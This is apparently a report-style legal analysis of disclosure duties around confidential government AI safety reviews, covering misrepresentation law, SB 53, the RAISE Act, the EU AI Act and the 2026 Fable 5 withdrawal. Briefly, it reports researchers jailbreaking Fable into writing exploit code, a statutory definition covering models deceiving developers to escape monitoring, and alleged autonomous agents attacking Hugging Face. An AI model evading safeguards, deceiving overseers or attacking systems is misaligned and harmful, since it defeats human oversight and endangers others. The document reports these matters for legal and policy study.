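State law governs most claims of misrepresentation, so the answer depends partly on the state. Judges often rely on the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The usual starting point, according to Azmat's *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (2025), is that contract and tort law impose no general duty to disclose, but anyone who chooses to share information must add to it if it would otherwise mislead.

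Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists five situations in which a party to a business deal has a duty to speak:

- The parties have a relationship of trust, like that between a lawyer and a client.
- A partial or ambiguous statement would mislead the other side without further facts.
- New information has made an earlier statement untrue or misleading.
- A party made a false statement without expecting anyone to act on it, then learns that the other side is about to.
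- The other side is mistaken about a basic fact and, given the relationship, the customs of the trade or other circumstances, would reasonably expect to hear the truth.

A seller that keeps quiet in one of these situations can be liable as if it had denied the fact. According to the legal text *Negligent Nondisclosure*, a party that negligently leaves out facts is also liable if what it did disclose creates a false impression. Section 161 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a similar list, but the usual remedy under it is to let the buyer cancel the contract, while a tort claim leads to damages.

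A buyer's question can require a seller to disclose more. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Hill v. Jones* (1986), a couple buying a house noticed a ripple in the wooden floor and asked if termites had caused it. The sellers replied that it was water damage. A broken heater had damaged that part of the house, but the sellers also knew about past termites and didn't mention them. The court held that the question obliged them to disclose what they knew about termites, and sent the case back for a jury to decide. A hospital that asks specifically about successful attacks on a model may therefore have a better claim than one that asks nothing. However, the court wrote its general disclosure rule for sales of private homes, and judges expect businesses to protect their own interests.

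The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kaloti Enterprises, Inc. v. Kellogg Sales Co.* (2005) involved a deal closer to a software sale. Kellogg had decided to sell some snacks directly to large stores. Its agent took a $124,000 order from Kaloti, a wholesaler that resold those snacks to the same stores, without mentioning the change. The court held that a business must disclose a material fact if it knows the other side is about to make the deal under a mistake about that fact, only the business knows the fact, the other side couldn't reasonably discover it, and the other side would reasonably expect to be told. The court ruled only on whether the claim could go ahead, so Kaloti still had to prove its allegations.

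A hospital that knows government findings are usually confidential would struggle to meet the last condition, so silence about those findings will often be lawful. The vendor's position is weaker if it knows of an unfixed flaw that makes the product dangerous for the job the hospital has described. Courts also disagree about how far businesses owe each other this duty. A federal appeals court wrote that two corporations with lawyers owe each other no duty to disclose, but the Wisconsin court later rejected that view as too broad.

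Courts tolerate half-truths less than silence. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1969), the sellers had advertised a house as an income-producing apartment building without mentioning that the apartments violated zoning rules. The buyer could have found this out from public records, but the court still let him cancel the purchase, writing that half-truths "may be as actionable as whole lies". A vendor that advertises a government test can't safely assume that small print in a system card will correct a misleading impression left by the advertisement.

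### Investors and customers

The U.S. Supreme Court clearly distinguished silence from half-truth in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. Macquarie's public offering documents did not discuss an international rule that would cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41%. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), a securities rule against misleading statements.

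The Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", meaning silence that the circumstances give no "special significance". A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. Even failing to disclose something the law requires doesn't violate the rule unless the omission makes a statement the speaker made misleading.

*Macquarie* concerns people who buy or sell securities. It would be relevant to someone who bought shares in Anthropic, which was pitching its stock to investors in October 2026, but it doesn't decide what Anthropic owes a hospital that pays to use Claude. Azmat argues that the Court's approach is also narrower than the common law of misrepresentation, because it depends on what a company literally said and gives too little weight to what the company was trying to hide.

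The idea of "special significance" is also useful outside securities law. If a developer has named its government testers in every system card and then leaves them out of one, readers may reasonably infer something from the omission. They can infer much less from the silence of a developer that has never mentioned government testing.

English law starts from the same rule. *Culpable Silence* quotes G.H. Treitel's textbook for the general rule that a person about to make a contract need not disclose material facts the other side doesn't know. But a half-truth can be a misrepresentation. *Should an Innocent Half-Truth Be an Actionable Misrepresentation*, a New Zealand article (Biggs, 2011), gives the example of a seller who truthfully describes a property as let but leaves out that the tenants have given notice. An English court let a buyer out of a purchase on similar facts in *Dimmock v Hallett*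 (1866). The Misrepresentation Act 1967 made damages easier to claim. Once a buyer shows that a false statement led it into the contract and caused a loss, the seller must prove it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. An English software company that repeats a developer's claim about testing would need better grounds for believing it than a sales brochure.

### The Federal Trade Commission

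The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without waiting for a customer to sue. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that would probably affect their choice. The agency looks at the overall impression and needn't prove the company meant to deceive anyone. It has used its powers to protect small businesses and nonprofits as well as households. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

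The FTC doesn't normally treat complete silence as deception, but it may treat it as unfair. In 1984 it ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors. It did not find the silence deceptive. A developer that hid a comparable danger from its customers might also be charged with unfairness, even if it had made no claims about testing.

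By 30 September 2026 the FTC was investigating several AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC requested marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas were meant to gather information about possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

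The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC uses these demands to collect evidence before it decides whether to sue, so they don't establish that either company deceived anyone. The public accounts don't mention claims about government reviews. Such claims could appear in the marketing materials, but nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the FTC is interested in them.

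### Four sentences a salesperson might use

"The government has tested this model" is the most modest of the four claims. A buyer would probably take it to mean that an agency had examined the version on sale and found nothing bad enough to hold it back. The claim would mislead if the agency had tested only an earlier version, had looked only at chemical weapons when the hospital had asked about hijacking, or had reported a serious flaw that was still unresolved. In September 2026, a seller of Mythos 5.1 could truthfully have said that UK AISI tested Anthropic's models, although the institute had not tested that one before release. A safer statement would name the agency, version, dates and subject of the test, if the agreement allows it, and add that the agency does not approve models.

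Most buyers would take "The model passed a government review" to mean that officials had set a standard and the model had met it, so the claim is false unless the vendor can point to a real standard. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has announced a pass mark for safety, and UK AISI expressly declines to call any system "safe". Falling below the NSA's threshold for covered models isn't a pass either, because a model with weak cyber capabilities may still have poor safeguards.

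In *Hill v. Jones*, the estate agent said the sellers' house had "passed" its termite inspection. The inspector had seen no sign of termites, but boxes on the patio hid old drill holes and a large indoor plant covered the damage. Nobody had told the inspector about the earlier infestation. Evaluators who get incomplete information about a model could similarly miss a flaw.

A claim to have passed may also break official policy on the use of NIST's name. A NIST regulation on test and calibration results, 15 CFR 200.113, forbids advertisers to refer to NIST or its results in a way that implies NIST approves, recommends or endorses a product. Under the same regulation, results apply only to the item tested, at the time of the test. NIST wrote the rule with measuring instruments in mind, and the secret testing agreements may have their own terms, but a vendor would be unwise to assume that CAISI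 is an exception. Since April 2024, an FTC rule has also prohibited businesses from falsely claiming or implying a government endorsement, and the FTC can seek civil penalties for violations.

If a salesperson says "We fixed everything the government reported", the buyer will probably assume that no known weaknesses remain and that someone has checked the repairs. The claim could be true even if the agency told the developer only part of what it found, which the 2026 order allows for classified cyber assessments. It would also mislead if the repair stopped one attack but not close variations, or hadn't reached the version that the hospital's software company rents. If the evaluators could not verify the repair, as happened with GPT-5.5, the developer could say that it changed the safeguards but the evaluators have not confirmed the result.

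"No serious problems were found" is the riskiest of the four. A buyer would assume that the evaluators had looked for the problems that matter to it, and that the salesperson knew the result. A seller might defend "serious" as a matter of opinion, but a buyer can reasonably expect the seller to know something that supports the opinion, and a software company that has never seen the findings does not. The Wisconsin court's definition of intentional misrepresentation includes a false statement that a seller makes recklessly, "without caring whether it was true or false".

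Even a developer that knows the result may not be allowed to disclose it, because favourable findings are as confidential as unfavourable ones. If vendors ask for permission to publish only when results are good, buyers will hear accurate statements that together make the reviews look much more favourable than they were.

### Does secrecy excuse the vendor?

Secrecy can excuse a vendor for withholding a finding, but it doesn't excuse a reassuring claim, because no secrecy rule requires the vendor to make one. A salesperson can tell customers, "We don't discuss confidential government reviews, and you shouldn't infer a good or bad result from that." It helps to give this answer for every model, because if the company drops it whenever the news is good, customers will soon learn that it signals bad news.

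Kellogg's agent said a confidentiality agreement had kept it from warning Kaloti, but the claim still went ahead. The agreement even helped Kaloti, because the court inferred from it that Kaloti couldn't have learned about the new sales plan without being told. But Kellogg and its agent had made that agreement with each other and could have lifted it. A developer can't lift the government's classification, so a court would probably be more sympathetic to the developer's silence, though less so if the developer had chosen to advertise the review.

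The hardest case is a true statement that later becomes false. Suppose a developer announces that it knows of no successful attack on its safeguards, and a month later the NSA shows two of its cleared engineers a successful attack that is classified. The law of misrepresentation calls for a correction, but the engineers can't explain why the announcement is wrong. They could try to have it taken down, but removing it might be a clue. A dated statement about the company's own tests would avoid most of the problem, because it would still be true after the briefing.

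A seller can also break a warranty without knowing it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a factual claim about a product can become a warranty even if the seller never uses that word. Courts haven't settled how far these rules apply to software that customers use over the internet, but an explicit promise in the contract can bind the vendor either way. A vendor that promises "no known critical vulnerabilities" takes a risk if some of its staff may know of vulnerabilities they can't tell its lawyers about.

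A buyer may need to have the claim in the contract. In *Hill v. Jones*, the contract stated that no representation outside it bound the sellers, but the court held that the clause couldn't protect them from their own fraud. Other states, notably Delaware, are more willing to enforce a business buyer's clear promise that it did not rely on outside statements. Some states also restrict tort claims for purely financial losses. *Kaloti* made only a narrow exception for fraud, as CaseMine's *Kellogg Enterprises Duty to Disclose and Fraud Exception to Economic Loss Doctrine* explains. One narrow version of that exception excludes lies about the product's quality, which could include false claims about a model's safeguards.

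### When secrets make a case impossible to try

A secret can also prevent a court from deciding who was right. The leading contract case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12 stealth aircraft for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. The project fell almost two years behind schedule, and in January 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract, blamed the companies and demanded about $1.35 billion back.

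The companies argued in their defence that the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft. To test this, their lawyers needed details of two secret Air Force planes. Ten members of the legal team got access to classified material, but military secrets leaked during two witness interviews, and the Air Force said further questioning would be too dangerous. The trial court then stopped the inquiry. Lower courts eventually ruled for the government without deciding whether the defence was sound.

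The Supreme Court thought it unfair to let the government's claim go ahead while secrecy blocked a plausible defence. Neither side could win, so the Court left the money where it was on the day the companies sued, a result Justice Scalia called "very rough" equity. The government did not get its $1.35 billion back, and the companies lost their bid to restore an earlier award of $1.2 billion.

A vendor might make the same argument against a hospital, saying that only a classified report would show whether its claim about the model was true, so the court should leave the parties as they are. That would usually suit the vendor, because the hospital would already have paid.

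Applying *General Dynamics* this way would extend it considerably. The Court relied on its power to shape remedies in government contract disputes, limited its decision to those disputes, and called it a last resort. It also reasoned that both sides had accepted the risk of secrecy, because they were building a secret aircraft under a contract that had once been classified. A hospital that buys a program for writing discharge letters has not accepted that risk.

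The state secrets privilege can still defeat a lawsuit between private parties. Only the government can invoke it. Usually the court excludes the secret evidence and the trial continues, but sometimes the case cannot be tried without that evidence. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a libel suit against *Penthouse* magazine because the trial would have exposed secrets about the Navy's work with marine mammals.

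Many disputes about AI testing would not require anyone to open a classified report. The hospital could show that no review took place, that the agency tested a different version, or that the salesperson did not know the result.

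## What must developers disclose in any case?

California, New York and the European Union each require developers by law to disclose some of what they know about a frontier model's dangers, whether or not a government has tested the model. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. None of these laws requires a developer to publish a government's findings as such, but a developer may have to report a weakness the government found if its own tests also reveal it.

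Testers may discover just before a model's release that they can defeat its safeguards against cyber misuse. Whom the developer must tell depends on which law applies, who did the testing, and how much of an attack the model can carry out alone.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

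A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can meet these requirements with a system card, a document that developers were already publishing voluntarily.

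The clause on outside evaluators doesn't require the developer to name them or publish their reports, and the law doesn't specify whether a government body counts as a "third party". The developer must summarise results only from assessments made under its own framework, which large developers must also publish. CAISI's results arguably belong in the summary if the framework makes its tests part of the company's risk assessment, but the developer could argue that they don't if CAISI tested the model separately.

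The weakness in the example must also concern a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it counts if the model gives a human expert-level help. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

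So if the broken safeguards only let a criminal get help writing malicious code, SB 53 may not require the developer to disclose them. The risk could qualify if a criminal can name a target and have the model carry out the attack on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra's unaided success against Zero Energy makes the second case realistic, but the developer would still have to judge whether such an attack could plausibly cause a billion dollars of damage.

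Many weaknesses that matter to a hospital fall far below that level. For example, the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were serious for users but probably not catastrophic under the law's definition.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Customers can sue under the general law on misleading claims but not under this rule. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers.

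### What a developer may black out

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

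In the example, the developer could remove the prompts that defeated the safeguards, but it would have more trouble showing that it needed to hide the failure itself. A fair redaction notice might read, "We have removed the method our testers used, to protect public safety." If the NSA had found the weakness and classified it, the notice might have to be vaguer, or there might be none.

Nobody checks redactions before publication. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can also leave out a great deal without redacting anything, and it doesn't have to explain those omissions. A customer therefore can't assume that a system card without redactions is complete.

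Under another provision, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An agreement with CAISI that forbids a developer to reveal a finding could therefore override the duty to publish it. If the agreement forbids any mention of the review, it could also override the duty to explain the redaction. The public can't check whether the agreements contain either restriction while they are secret.

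A good counterargument is that the older agreements are probably not contracts, since Jackson described the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic as not legally binding. The renegotiated versions may differ. Even a binding agreement would excuse the developer only from duties that it makes impossible to perform, so the developer would still have to summarise its own tests.

### Reports that only the state reads

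Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to other parts of government, including federal agencies. From 2027 it will publish a yearly report of anonymised totals, from which a hospital won't be able to learn whether its own supplier had an incident.

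The definition of an incident covers death or injury from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception, so a safeguard that fails in a test is not an incident.

Even a real attack may not meet the definition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. An attack that injured no one and caused less than a billion dollars of damage would fall outside the definition unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way it describes. The complaint's caption cites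 California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are older and broader than SB 53.

A developer also can't use a contract to stop staff who manage catastrophic risks from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. This could protect an engineer who reported that the company seemed to be hiding the broken safeguard. It doesn't protect staff who tell customers, and a state law can't authorise anyone to reveal federal classified information.

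### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds, transparency report contents, narrow definition of a catastrophic cyberattack, and grounds for redaction, and both require developers to explain redactions. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from New York's freedom of information law.

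New York's Act has no exception for federal contracts, a difference that could matter a lot for government reviews. The Act lets a developer redact information to comply with a federal law, but a promise to CAISI is not a law. To withhold a finding because of that promise, the developer would need to justify the redaction on another ground, such as national security, or persuade a court that the federal agreement overrides the state's rule. The two states could therefore treat the same sentence in a system card differently.

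New York also gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the fine for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. Customers still can't sue under the Act, and only the attorney general can go to court over a missing report or incident notice. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will review the incident reports. It can also write further rules, including new publication requirements, so it could eventually require developers to disclose more about safeguards than California does.

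New York opened its registration portal for large developers in November 2026, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state will publish a list of registered developers. A bank can use the list to check that its supplier has registered, but the state does not assess the model as part of registration.

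Some people want the states to go further. A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Narayan (2026) suggested in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange their confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. Narayan's plan would inform more officials, while the audits might produce something customers could read.

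### Could Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order doesn't cancel any state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. As of early December 2026, no Justice Department suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known.

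Congress has considered two drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the House draft, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", but would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws too, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

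Both remained proposals in early December, so SB 53 was still in force and developers had to plan for New York's start date. If a federal law replaced the state laws, customers might lose little as long as it still required a public report. Much would depend on whether the law let federal agencies decide what the report could say about the agencies' own tests.

### The EU AI Act

California's report goes to the public, whereas the comparable European disclosures go directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Unlike either American law, the EU AI Act also gives companies that build on a model a right to information about it. The Act applies to American developers that put their models on the European market.

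Under Article 53, the developer must give those companies documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and lets them meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of product it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, licence, release date and means of distribution
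- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to build the model into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

The list does not include test results, which Annex XI places in the file that the developer keeps for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A software vendor could still argue that it can't have a good understanding of a model's limitations if nobody tells it that the safeguards fail. The developer could reply that Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The developer has the better argument for withholding details of how the safeguards work, but not for withholding the fact that they fail.

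A hospital that buys the vendor's finished program has no such right. Article 53 covers companies that build AI systems, so the hospital depends on what the vendor passes on.

Developers of the most capable models have extra duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is one voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means.

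Signatories to the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model. The report explains how the developer assessed each systemic risk, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines that reasoning. SB 53 has no comparable rule, so a weakness discovered two weeks after launch might not appear in a Californian report until the developer releases its next model.

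The Code also covers a broader range of cyber risks than the American laws. It includes models that make large, sophisticated attacks easier for humans, as well as models that attack on their own. A failed safeguard against cyber misuse would therefore usually belong in the model report even if a human directs the attack.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. Article 78 requires the AI Office and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect any trade secrets, national security interests and classified information they receive. A hospital that asked the AI Office for the full report would very probably not get it.

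### Where the finding ends up

The table assumes that the developer's own staff defeated the safeguards before release, as part of the company's regular risk assessment.

| Law | What the regulator gets | What the public gets | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public report, with no separate filing unless the risk also arises from internal use | A summary of the result, if the model could cause a catastrophe by attacking largely alone | The public report |
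| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, unless the new office asks for more | The same | The public report |
| EU AI Act and Code | The finding and the developer's response, in the model report | At most a general description of the risk and the safeguards | The software vendor gets documentation and may ask about limitations; the hospital gets the public summary |

Developers that signed the Code's transparency chapter promise to respond within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, when a company building on their model asks for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A vendor that sells in Europe could use this commitment to ask directly about the cyber safeguards. Before passing the answer to an American hospital, it would have to check the terms on which it received it.

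If CAISI had found the weakness instead, the testing agreement might take precedence over SB 53, but perhaps not over New York's Act. If the NSA had found it and classified the result, neither state could make the developer publish it.

### Can American secrecy conflict with a European duty?

Secrecy can conflict with these disclosure duties, but the Code removes part of the conflict by letting developers redact the model report they send to the AI Office where national security laws that apply to them require it. A developer whose cleared engineers had learned of the weakness from the NSA could leave that finding out of the report without breaking the Code.

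A promise to CAISI to keep an unclassified finding confidential is harder to deal with, because a contract is not a national security law. Under the Code, a developer has to share outside evaluators' reports only as far as its existing confidentiality duties allow, so it could withhold CAISI's document. It would still have to tell the AI Office whether its safeguards work. If CAISI had shown that they don't, an honest answer might reveal what the developer had promised to keep secret.

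The Act itself is stricter than the Code. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer, with no exception for another country's secrecy laws. Article 78 requires European officials to keep the information confidential once they receive it, but doesn't make it legal in the United States to send it. If the Commission insisted on seeing a classified finding, the developer might have to choose between committing a crime in the United States and risking a European fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No dispute of this kind has become public, and the Commission would have good diplomatic reasons to avoid one.

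Most developers could avoid the conflict by having staff who had seen nothing confidential repeat the test and giving the AI Office the new result. A developer could also ask CAISI for permission to share the original result, or negotiate an exception for foreign regulators before it signs a testing agreement. Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and no American agreement would bind them if they found the same weakness.

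## What does the secrecy mean for buyers?

Government reviews began to disrupt customers' access to AI models in June 2026, two months before the White House finished its framework. Anthropic withdrew two new models three days after launching them, and OpenAI offered its new flagship model to only about 20 customers. Most of what customers learned about the reasons came from the companies' announcements.

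### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

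In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption and said its other models would keep working, but it couldn't give a date for the return of Fable or Mythos. It also couldn't fully explain the order, because the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable, but they had given it only verbal evidence.

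On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. It traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

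Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but at least one outside expert agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other publicly available models didn't also pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

The US government helped test Fable before launch, joining UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A customer reassured by that testing would still have lost access to the model three days after launch.

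On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible", so a hospital whose software vendor uses the model through one of those clouds may have waited longer.

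Before Fable returned, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A discharge letter would be unlikely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier, but the vendor's programmers might find Fable less useful than before.

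Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no scores or test conditions. A customer might wonder why the government had pulled the model if CAISI thought so well of the old safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals.

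### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) told customers that the government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told officials about their participation. In a public message quoted by the Center for American Progress, chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

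OpenAI promised general access "in the coming weeks" and argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users including businesses and cyber defenders. It didn't mention any specific government finding and, according to O'Brien, hadn't named any of the approved customers.

Everyone else got the model on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reported that CAISI ran the review and that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. Those changes could have been to the model, its safeguards or the launch plan. A buyer that had studied the June preview's system card would have needed to check whether the card still described the product.

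It isn't clear that the government "approved" these models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But a White House official told CNBC in July that the White House doesn't approve releases and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC story. A buyer can safely conclude only that officials had stopped objecting to the sale.

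These events also created a new compliance problem for customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Such controls wouldn't have preserved access for a bank's American staff in June, because Anthropic cut off all users. They might help if a future order leaves access open to customers that can show who their users are.

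### Some buyers know more than others

Trusted partners have the biggest advantage because they can try a model in their own work before their competitors can buy it. Scientific American reported that early access under the June order is partly meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A large bank in the scheme could use a new model to find holes in its own software before criminals get the model. Because the model is going through this process, the bank might also guess that the NSA considers the model's cyber capabilities unusually strong.

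But partners may not see the government's findings, because the order provides for sharing them only with AI developers and researchers. The large bank tries the model and learns how well it reads loan files, but it may know no more than a small bank about what the NSA found.

Anthropic used to choose its own partners through Glasswing, and OpenAI did the same through a similar programme called Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to dictate who got access, and one said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts. A White House official responded that any engagement with the government was voluntary. In June, Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the House draft on AI regulation, had complained that political appointees were deciding access company by company, with no law or oversight.

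A company that wants to join the scheme has little information about it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, although outsiders didn't understand how the scheme worked. The government has also withheld its letters to developers about which partners could have access. A community bank therefore can't easily find out how to qualify, or whether a larger competitor already has.

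Federal agencies have a different advantage because they get help with their own testing. On 18 March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared purchasing for the federal government. The agreement supports USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out AI models. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

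Under the agreement, CAISI helps agencies work out how to measure a model's performance, security and functionality in their everyday tasks. ExecutiveGov adds reliability to that list. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also promises guidelines for assessing a system before use and tools for measuring it afterwards. A hospital would want to measure the same qualities, but most hospitals would have to work out the methods and pay for the tests themselves.

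In its announcement, NIST describes methods and doesn't mention giving agencies the confidential results of CAISI's reviews. That makes the federal advantage easier to share with private buyers, because CAISI could publish a good way to test a letter-writing program without revealing anything about a particular model. In its AI Action Plan, the administration has already asked CAISI to publish evaluation guidelines for agencies. A private buyer could use the same guidelines, though it would still lack the shared platform.

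### Questions a security review leaves open

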